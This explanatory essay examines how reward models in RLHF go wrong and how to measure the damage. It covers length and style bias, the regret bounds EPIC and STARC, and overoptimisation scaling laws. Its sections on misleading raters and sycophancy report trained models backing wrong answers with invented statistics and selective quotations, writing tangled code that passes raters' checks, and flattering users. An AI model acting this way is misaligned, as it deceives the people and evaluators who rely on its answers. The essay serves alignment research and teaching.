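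The best-known shared error is favouring longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a paper on correcting such biases, cites several studies in which raters tended to choose the longer answer, and one in which training greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the data. Penalising length can cause other errors, because long answers are sometimes better. The paper cites two methods that weakened the link between length and score, but both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

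### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

A policy trained on raters' judgements may learn to exploit the raters' weaknesses. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on two tasks with known answers. In the first task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and raters had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to judge it.

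| Task and reward | Rise in raters' approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

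Training made the models barely more accurate, if at all. They supported wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations, and wrote tangled programs that passed the raters' own checks. The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they weren't putting in less effort.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the story experiments. The code cut each story so short that the policy could rarely have worked out the answer. GPT-4o judged that the remaining text didn't contain the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model's input didn't include the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check whether the argument was true.

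They repeated the experiment that used the Chatbot Arena reward model, but gave both the policy and the reward model the full story and used a newer base model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer base model but again shortened the stories for the policy and hid them from the reward model, the policy learned little beyond guessing. They did not rerun the human study or the other two experiments, but they found that the code also truncated about a third of the programming problems. The original team told them that the limited information was intentional.

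The original experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training makes assistants more misleading. It is better evidence of what happens when a reward model can't check the facts, as is often the case with personal advice, where neither the rater nor the reward model knows the people involved. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk. In a well-known case involving users' feedback, OpenAI withdrew a flattering GPT-4o update in 2025.

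*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating from evaluators. In a shopping test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

A policy can be sycophantic before preference training begins, so its sycophancy doesn't prove that the preference data is at fault. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of small open models at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after it. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The models were trained with DPO or a related method, so the study doesn't test the effect of a separate reward model.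 Its results are still a good reason to measure the policy's sycophancy before and after preference training. If the policy was already sycophantic beforehand, the reward model may have failed to correct the problem rather than caused it.

### Inherited errors and invented shortcuts

Reward models also make mistakes that their raters never made, because training strengthens any pattern that helps to predict the labels, even one unrelated to quality. More varied labels or a change in training may be enough to fix these mistakes, but the developer needs better judgements to fix errors that came from the raters.

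Controlled pairs help distinguish errors that a reward model inherited from its raters from errors that only the model makes. The two answers in a pair have the same content but differ in one feature, such as an added paragraph of padding. The developer has the raters compare the answers and the reward model score them. If the raters prefer the padded answer and the model scores it higher, the model has probably inherited the raters' error. If the raters prefer the original but the model scores the padded answer higher, the model has learned a shortcut that the raters don't share.

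*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) applies this method to length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For all but vagueness, the researchers sampled 100 questions per feature and recruited 300 crowdworkers per study. They didn't use crowdworkers for vagueness because judging it often required specialist knowledge. In one technical example, most people preferred an answer with specific details, while the reward model gave a higher score to a list of broad headings with almost no content.

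The direction of disagreements is another clue, and it can be checked on existing pairs. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, GPT-4o disagreed with people's choices 419 times. In 248 of those cases (59%), people chose the shorter answer and GPT-4o chose the longer one. If GPT-4o had favored longer answers only as much as people did, about half the disagreements would have gone each way.

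*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows that a reward model can learn to score longer answers higher even when it can't have learned this from raters' preferences. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's early data after swapping some of the labels at random. With half the labels swapped, the data contained no information about which answer people preferred, but the scores still had a correlation of 0.39 with length. With clean labels the correlation was 0.16, although the two figures use different measures of correlation.

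Swapping a small share of the labels barely reduced accuracy, which fell by only 0.9 points when 10% were swapped. The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. When Wu swapped 30% of the labels, swapping those of the pairs with the widest score gaps left the reward model largely intact, but swapping those of the closest pairs nearly destroyed what it had learned. Real raters are likely to make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so experiments with random errors probably understate the damage.

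### Style against substance

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models favour correctness over style. It has 1,327 prompts on chat, safety, maths and code, each with a right and a wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising the stronger writer. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists.

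Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong answer gives nine comparisons per prompt. The styles match in three of them. The right answer has the richer style in another three, which are easy, and the wrong answer has it in the last three, which are hard.

One prompt is about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. The right answer says it illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model gave the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

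| Reward model | Easy | Same style | Hard | Effect of correctness | Effect of richer style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 0.82 | 1.46 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | −0.26 |

The last two columns are a rough calculation from the published accuracies. If being right adds $c$ to the score gap and a richer style adds $s$, the Bradley-Terry formula gives

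$$\text{easy accuracy} = \sigma(c+s), \qquad \text{hard accuracy} = \sigma(c-s)$$

and these two equations determine $c$ and $s$. The Skywork model had the highest average accuracy of the nearly 40 tested, but style affected its choices slightly more than correctness did. On hard comparisons in maths and code, it was right only about 30% of the time.

SOLAR favours the plainer answer, so its hard accuracy, the best in the table, doesn't show that it ignores style. It is also worse than the others at recognising the right answer when the styles match. A developer should therefore look for high accuracy on pairs with matching styles and similar accuracy on the easy and hard comparisons.

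Some of the apparent style bias may be reasonable. GPT-4o produced the short answers by summarising the long ones, and a summary of a mathematical solution can leave out steps that a reader needs. The test also covered only reward models from 2024, and newer ones seem to have improved on at least one related weakness. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether five reward models favoured answers that agreed with a user's suggestion. All five did, but the bias was much weaker in the four newer models than in the older one.

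### Rewording that keeps the meaning

A good reward model shouldn't change its ranking because of a typo. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters RewardBench's prompts and answers in 28 ways that shouldn't change which answer is better. Some changes resemble everyday noise, such as paraphrases, misspellings and extra spaces. Others are meant to mislead the model, such as adding the comment "# bad" after every line of a correct program and "# good" after every line of a faulty one.

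All ten reward models tested lost accuracy when the test was changed, sometimes falling below 50%. Traps usually did more harm than ordinary noise, but noise also caused large drops. Of the seven models that gave each answer a score, the most accurate on the original test lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

In the maths section of the original RewardBench, every right answer puts its result in a box and every wrong answer puts it under the heading "Answer". Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from over 95% to as low as 73%, so some of the high scores on that section came from recognising the format.

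The team then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For an answer $y$ with human rating $h$ and a machine-written paraphrase $\tilde y$, the loss was

$$\big(r(x,y)-h\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly training penalises a difference between the two scores.

| RewardBench section | Ordinary training: original test | Ordinary training: altered test | Paraphrase penalty: original test | Paraphrase penalty: altered test |
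|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty helped against kinds of alteration that were absent from training, which suggests that the model learned something general. But it lowered accuracy on every section of the original test. The model also did worse on the safety section of the altered test, possibly because the training data had no examples aimed at safety.

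Rewording tests let the developer reuse old labels instead of paying for new ones. They find shortcuts that the reward model developed on its own but miss errors it learned from raters. For example, a paraphrase of a flattering letter is still flattering, so a reward model that gives flattery too much credit can pass by scoring both versions equally high.

### The goblin investigation

Controlled pairs test only for weaknesses that someone has already thought of. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a problem that nobody at OpenAI had anticipated. The company's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures, and it traced the habit to a reward.

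The first clue came from people. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few mentions of goblins and asked colleagues to include the word in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increase didn't seem alarming at the time.

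ChatGPT's use of words such as "goblin" grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Per response, it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT. If the cause had been an internet fad, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

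Next, OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that didn't, and to check how each reward signal scored them. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

That explained the goblins in Nerdy responses, but they also appeared in other responses, where the reward did not apply. OpenAI tracked the words through training, with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. It thinks that reusing the model's outputs as training examples reinforced the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons; most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

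OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company also gave Codex an instruction that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

The 76.2% figure isn't conclusive alone, because OpenAI hasn't published the number of datasets or the size of the score differences. If there were 21 datasets, which would fit the percentage, the signal favoured creatures in 16 of them. A fair coin tossed 21 times lands heads at least 16 times just over 1% of the time, and an audit that checks many words against many signals will find a few such results by chance. The case is convincing because the suspect signal belonged to the same personality that produced most of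 the goblins.

The comparison also doesn't show exactly what the signal rewarded. Outputs with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the signal was supposed to encourage playfulness. To find out, one could take an output that calls a software fault a "little goblin", change the phrase to "little bug", and score both versions. OpenAI hasn't said whether the signal was a learned reward model, but the test would work either way.

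Raters comparing two answers might never have objected to a mention of a goblin. OpenAI notes that a single one can be harmless or even charming, and that the overuse only becomes obvious over thousands of answers. Developers need to count words and phrases across whole samples of output and compare each new policy's counts with those of the last one. When a count jumps, they can run the same audit on the reward.

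### Getting better judgements

Once tests show that raters share an error, the developer needs judgements that don't contain it. The simplest step is to give raters more time. Wen and colleagues' raters had three minutes for a story of about 5,000 tokens, and they misjudged over 40% of answers even before the model was trained with reinforcement learning. The answer key came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. More time helps when careful reading can reveal the mistake, but it doesn't give raters knowledge they lack or stop them from favouring flattery.

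Paying raters more for correct decisions may not help much either. Raters in the story task earned twice as much for a correct decision, but the trained model still misled them. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where people checked labels suggested by an AI system, bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. People who had to correct the labels they marked as wrong let more errors through.

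Wu's experiment suggests that asking raters to explain their choices is not a good safeguard, because a fluent reason is weak evidence of a settled preference. He had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers, and sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants failed to notice 91% of 200 such swaps. One person praised the "specific and accurate information" in a muddled answer that they had just rejected.

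Dropping inconsistent raters can help, but it also changes whose views count. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings moved by over 13 points on a 100-point scale, so those raters' answers leaned in particular directions rather than canceling out.

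Experts can catch false claims that sound plausible to everyone else, but they are expensive and still disagree with each other. The experts who judged pairs of research reports disagreed on nearly 30% of them. Experts' knowledge may also be too general for the case. For example, a family mediator rating advice about a user's quarrel with a sister over money would know a lot about such quarrels but nothing about the sister.

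A language model can help raters by writing critiques that point out possible faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) found that model-written critiques caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. Wen and colleagues note that few studies have tested this kind of help on subtle, misleading errors, where raters need it most. A critic can also share the raters' weakness and praise the same confident answer.

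Replacing the raters with a judge model and written criteria has a similar problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model using criteria that emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. It wrongly agreed with users 2.95 points more often than a model trained using criteria that played those values down. This shows that emphasising such values can encourage flattery, but it doesn't show that this usually happens, because the researchers had searched for values likely to cause problems.

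Having raters wait until they know the outcome removes some errors that more time or expertise cannot fix. In the shopping experiment described earlier, a chatbot trained on ratings given after simulated outcomes left customers satisfied even once they learned what they had bought. But this method depends on how accurate the simulation is, and real outcomes are still hard to use for personal advice, as with the letter to the sister.

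Researchers can test whether a form of help works by giving it to non-experts and having experts check their answers, a method called sandwiching. Bowman and colleagues (2022) used it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, where participants chatted with an unreliable language model while answering difficult exam questions and questions about passages they had too little time to read. They did substantially better than either the model alone or people without help. The participants couldn't see the correct answers, which the researchers used only for scoring.

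Khan and colleagues (2024) tested a more elaborate kind of help in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two language models that could read a story argued for opposite answers to a question about it, and people who couldn't read the story chose between the answers. The people chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. The opposing argument gave them a way to catch false claims, but the reward model in Wen and colleagues' story experiments had no such way.

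Both experiments relied on questions with known answers. A developer could run a similar experiment on personal advice by giving crowdworkers a critique of each of the three letters and comparing their choices with those of three family mediators. But if the mediators split two to one, the developer couldn't tell whether a crowdworker who sided with the minority had made a mistake.

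## Why a small test error can lead to a badly trained model

Suppose a developer has solved all these problems. The raters share no errors, and the reward model ranks answers just as they would, except for one in every 1,000 of the policy's answers, which is bad but gets the top score. It might be a beautifully written letter that threatens to take the sister to court.

The fault would barely change accuracy on a test of random pairs. Only about 0.2% of pairs contain a bad answer, so accuracy falls by at most about 0.2 percentage points. A test of 1,000 pairs would include about two such pairs, and its margin of error can be nearly three percentage points.

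Best-of-n returns a bad answer whenever at least one of the n drafts is bad. The probability of this is $1 - 0.999^n$, which is 1.6% for best-of-16 and 63% for best-of-1,000.

Reinforcement learning can also make a rare bad answer common. Suppose the original policy gives a bad answer 0.1% of the time, and the reward model scores that answer 5 and every other answer 0. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the bad answer 13% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, it does so 96% of the time.

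The test weights each answer by how often the starting policy writes it, and optimisation changes those frequencies. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this kind of error decision-dependent, because training the policy changes which answers the reward model has to score. In the example, a much larger sample from the starting policy would have included some bad answers. But a trained policy may also write answers that the starting policy almost never wrote, and no sample of practical size would include those.

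### Regret

Regret is the quality lost by optimising the reward model and not the true objective. Write $r^*$ for an answer's true quality, $\hat r$ for the reward model's score, and $J(\pi)$ for the average true quality of the answers that policy $\pi$ writes. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\hat\pi$ is the one the developer ends up with,

$$\text{regret} = J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)$$

Suppose that, in the example, ordinary answers are worth just under 1 and score just under 1, while the bad answer is worth 0 and scores 1. The starting policy's regret is then about 0.001 and best-of-1,000's is about 0.63, so the developer would have done far better not to use the reward model at all.

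A short calculation shows which errors matter. If $\hat\pi$ gets at least as high an average score from the reward model as $\pi^*$ does, then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big|\hat r - r^*\big| + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big|\hat r - r^*\big|$$

The first term is the reward model's average error on the best policy's answers, and the second is its average error on the trained policy's answers. A held-out test normally measures neither, because its answers come from the starting policy or from other language models.

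### When a small error is enough

How much can the error grow between one set of answers and another? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, answer this with a quantity called coverage. For a policy $\pi$ and a starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, it is

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

This equals 1 if the policy hasn't changed. It equals 1,000 if the policy writes only the bad answer that used to appear once in 1,000 times. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's answers. A standard inequality then gives

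$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big|\hat r - r^*\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{C(\pi)\,\varepsilon^2}$$

In the example, $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.001, which looks excellent. For the policy that always writes the bad answer, the limit is $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.001} = 1$. This is the full value of a good answer, and the policy does lose that much.

So a small test error guarantees low regret under two conditions. The starting policy must already produce the best policy's answers reasonably often, which keeps $C(\pi^*)$ small. The optimisation must also stop before the trained policy concentrates on answers the starting policy rarely produced, which keeps $C(\hat\pi)$ small.

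No algorithm removes the need for the first condition. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method of using a reward model, there are cases in which regret is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C^*\varepsilon^2}$, where $C^*$ is the largest coverage value allowed for the comparison policy. With $C^* = 100$ and a typical error $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, regret in those cases is at least 0.25.

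For best-of-n, they show that regret is at most roughly

$$\frac{C(\pi^*)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term falls with n because a larger batch of drafts is more likely to include a good one. The second rises because it is also more likely to include one that the reward model badly overrates. They also construct cases in which regret really does grow like the second term. Even with the best choice of n, regret in the worst cases shrinks only like $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, which for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is about 0.05 and not 0.01. Best-of-n does better if no answer is much rarer under the starting policy than under the best one, but this is a strict requirement.

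Their alternative method penalises coverage itself, using the chi-squared divergence, which equals $(C(\pi)-1)/2$. They tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With best-of-n, accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the reward model's score kept rising. With the alternative, accuracy levelled off. The developer still has to choose the strength of the penalty, and the best strength depends on $\varepsilon$, which nobody knows exactly.

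The usual KL penalty is more permissive. If a policy always gives an answer it used to give once in 1,000 times, coverage rises to 1,000 but KL divergence rises only to $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$. The problem is worse when errors are rarer and have larger scores. Suppose one answer in a million scores 1,000 and the others score about 0. A policy that gives that answer 1% of the time has an average score of 10, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies reward models with such heavy-tailed errors, where enormous errors are rare but still common enough that a policy may earn a very high score despite a KL penalty, with no gain in true quality. Capping the reward removes this danger, but it wouldn't help in the first example, where the bad answer scores barely more than the good ones.

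These are worst-case results, so they show that a low test error alone can't rule out failure, not that a typical reward model with a low test error will fail.

### EPIC

A developer might avoid this problem by comparing the reward model with the true reward directly, over a wide range of answers. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to do this, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It is meant to judge a learned reward without training a policy on it, because a policy can do well by luck even when the reward is wrong. For example, if a user prefers A to B to C and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the policy will still choose A. The mistake shows only when A is unavailable and the policy picks C instead of B.

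EPIC applies to any task in which an agent moves from state to state and collects rewards along the way. An answer to a prompt is the simplest case, with a single step. The measure first removes differences that can't change the best policy. One such difference is potential shaping, which pays the agent a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the agent leaves:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

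Shaping changes the reward from $R(s,a,s')$ to $R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in $s'$, $\Phi$ is the bonus attached to each state, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. For single answers, shaping adds the same constant to the score of every answer to a given prompt. EPIC removes this constant by subtracting each prompt's average score.

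Suppose one reward model scores three answers to one prompt 1, 2 and 3, and three answers to another prompt 5, 6 and 7. A second model scores the same answers 12, 14 and 16 for the first prompt, and 0, 2 and 4 for the second. The raw scores have a correlation of −0.79. If we subtract each model's average score for each prompt, the first model's scores become −1, 0 and 1 for both prompts and the second's become −2, 0 and 2, so the correlation is 1.

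The last step turns this correlation $\rho$ into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for a perfect match, 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites. Doubling all the scores doesn't change the distance. Ignoring scale is appropriate for a policy that is fully optimized for reward, but the scale of the scores matters when training includes a KL penalty.

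Gleave and colleagues prove that the distance limits regret. If $R$ is the true reward and $\hat R$ the learned one, the regret of the policy that is best for $\hat R$ is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R)$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the overall size of the true reward. The difficulty is in $K$. Nothing that either reward's best policy does may be more than $K$ times as common under that policy as in the data used for the comparison. If the data come from the starting policy in our example, $K$ has to be 1,000. An EPIC distance of 0.01 then allows a regret of 160 times the size of the reward, which is no limit at all. EPIC therefore needs data that cover what the trained policy will do, just as an accuracy test does.

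### STARC

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), which Gleave later co-wrote, argues that this bound measures regret against the wrong quantity. A developer wants to know how much quality a policy loses relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. The bound instead depends on the size of the reward, $\lVert R\rVert_2$, which can be enormous when that gap is tiny. For example, every action might lead to a coin toss worth plus or minus 1,000, with the actions otherwise differing by at most 1. The size of the reward is then about 1,000, but even the worst policy loses at most 1 on average, so a bound proportional to 1,000 would allow even that policy.

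They also show that the EPIC distance between two rewards can be positive even when both rank all policies identically, so a large EPIC distance doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

Their replacement is a family of measures called STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison. A STARC measure removes potential shaping and also ignores how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes, provided the average stays the same. It then rescales both rewards to a standard size and measures the distance $d$ between them. Now consider every switch from one policy to another that the learned reward rates at least as highly, and take the switch that loses the most true quality. Skalse and colleagues prove that

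$$L\,d \;\le\; \frac{\text{largest loss}}{\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)} \;\le\; U\,d$$

where $L$ and $U$ are positive constants for a given environment. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC measure had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, against 0.78 for EPIC.

However, the constants can be so large that a small $d$ still allows a large loss. Suppose a prompt has a million possible answers, half worth 1 and half worth 0, and the reward model scores them all correctly except for one bad answer, which it scores slightly above 1. A policy fully optimized against this reward model gives only that answer, so its true reward is 0. Yet with Euclidean distance, $d$ is only about 0.002. The theorem still holds, because $U$ must be at least 500 here, but a developer who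 saw a distance of 0.002 would probably think the reward model was good enough.

The distance is also hard to estimate in large environments. Skalse and colleagues compared rewards for a simulated robot arm by sampling its movements. Two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0, had an estimated distance of 0.90 because of noise. The estimates still put four alternative rewards in the right order.

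For helpfulness, a developer can't calculate either measure, because both need the true reward for every answer in the comparison. Raters only choose between answers, and they disagree. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks and suggest two alternatives. One is to fit a substitute reward to a large set of human data and compare other reward models with it. A model's distance from the true reward is then at most its distance from the substitute plus the substitute's distance from the true reward, but that second distance is still unknown. The other is to group reward models built by different methods and put more trust in the larger groups. That works only if the models don't share errors, and judge models often do, as we have seen.

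### Robots that pass the test and fail the task

Simulated robot tasks have a true reward, so researchers can check whether a reward model that scores well on test data also trains a good policy. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied three tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on someone's arm. They used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of recorded attempts and fitted a reward model to those labels. Then they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

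| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The policies failed because training maximised a faulty learned reward, not because the training was poor. In the reaching task, the failed policy averaged 45.0 under the learned reward, while the good policy averaged only 3.4.

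In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the recordings. The reward model could therefore predict the labels by favouring lower values of the spoon's position, even though the goal was to reduce its distance from the mouth. These two rules agree only until the spoon passes the mouth, and the trained policy moved it towards the back of the person's head. Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, meaning that the reward model relies on something that correlates with success in the data but doesn't cause it.

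Adding realistic errors to the labels made behaviour worse while test accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than others that had 98.5% and were trained on less data. A one-point gap is weak evidence by itself. The 1,770 pairs in the separate test set, for instance, came from only 60 recordings. But someone choosing a reward model by its accuracy would have expected the 99.5% models to produce better behaviour.

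Tien and colleagues had the true reward, so they also calculated each reward model's EPIC distance from it. On the recordings used to fit the reward models, those trained on noisy labels had smaller distances than those trained on clean ones. On the situations that the policies reached during reinforcement learning, the models trained on clean labels had smaller distances. This is an experimental example of the problem with $K$.

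The reward models here were tiny networks trained from scratch, so their failure rates are little evidence of how often reward models built on large language models fail. The same mechanism could still affect those larger models, for example when a policy keeps adding text because longer answers were usually better in the reward model's training data.

### The overoptimisation experiments

The best-known measurements of this effect in language models come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true quality throughout training would have taken a huge number of human labels, so they used InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in and treated its scores as the truth. The stand-in labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, choosing the one it scored higher in each pair. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used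 the rest to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked the score the stand-in gave its answers.

At first both scores rose. Later the stand-in's score fell as overoptimisation set in.

Gao and colleagues compared runs by their KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n there is a formula. Rank every possible answer by score and let $u$ be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. One draw from the starting policy is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, so the KL divergence is

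$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du \;=\; \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

| n | KL divergence from the formula | Chance of returning the one-in-1,000 bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | nearly 100% |

The formula assumes that the policy never writes the same answer twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that in general the formula gives only an upper limit on the KL divergence. If a policy can write just two answers, each half the time, the true KL divergence never exceeds 0.69, but the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000. The formula is very accurate for long answers. If no single answer has a probability above one in 100 million, it is off by at most 0.02 at n = 1,000.

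Gao and colleagues wrote $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and found that two simple curves fit the stand-in's score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The starting policy scores 0. The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ (not the KL penalty here) describes how quickly that gain wears off. Both constants differ between the methods. The second curve is unreliable near the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

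For best-of-n, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles the maximum gain. Quality falls back to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak comes at about 1,400 drafts, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. A training run can reach distances that best-of-n never will in practice.

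Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it at 60,000, where it still fit. That is better evidence for the curve than a good fit to data they had already seen. A developer might use such a curve to decide when to stop training, if it were fitted to fresh human judgements.

### Why quality falls and not just levels off

Random noise in the scores doesn't explain the fall. Suppose a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Choosing answers with high scores then picks out lucky noise as well as quality, and the expected gain in quality is the gain in score times

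$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

If the noise in the reward model's score has a third of the variance of quality, three-quarters of every gain in score is a real gain in quality. The answers improve less than the score does, but more optimisation never makes them worse.

Quality falls only if the errors get worse as the score rises. Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly because training moves the policy toward answers unlike those the reward model learned from, and patterns such as "longer is better" stop holding for these new answers. On their account, noise lowers the early gain $\alpha$, while the failure of these patterns causes most of $\beta$. The bad answer in our example is an error of the second kind, because the reward model makes its largest mistake on the answer it scores highest.

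### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger reward models held up better. As they grew, $\beta$ shrank smoothly for both methods, so quality peaked later and higher.

More data also helped, though the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data improved them substantially, but training four times on the same data did not.

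Gao and colleagues found that reward models with the same loss on held-out test pairs tended to reach similar true quality at best-of-1,000, whether that loss came from model size or the amount of training data. This gives some support to held-out tests, though they call the evidence weak. All their reward models also belonged to one family and learned from one source, so they probably made similar kinds of mistakes. Test loss is likely to be a poorer guide when reward models come from different makers.

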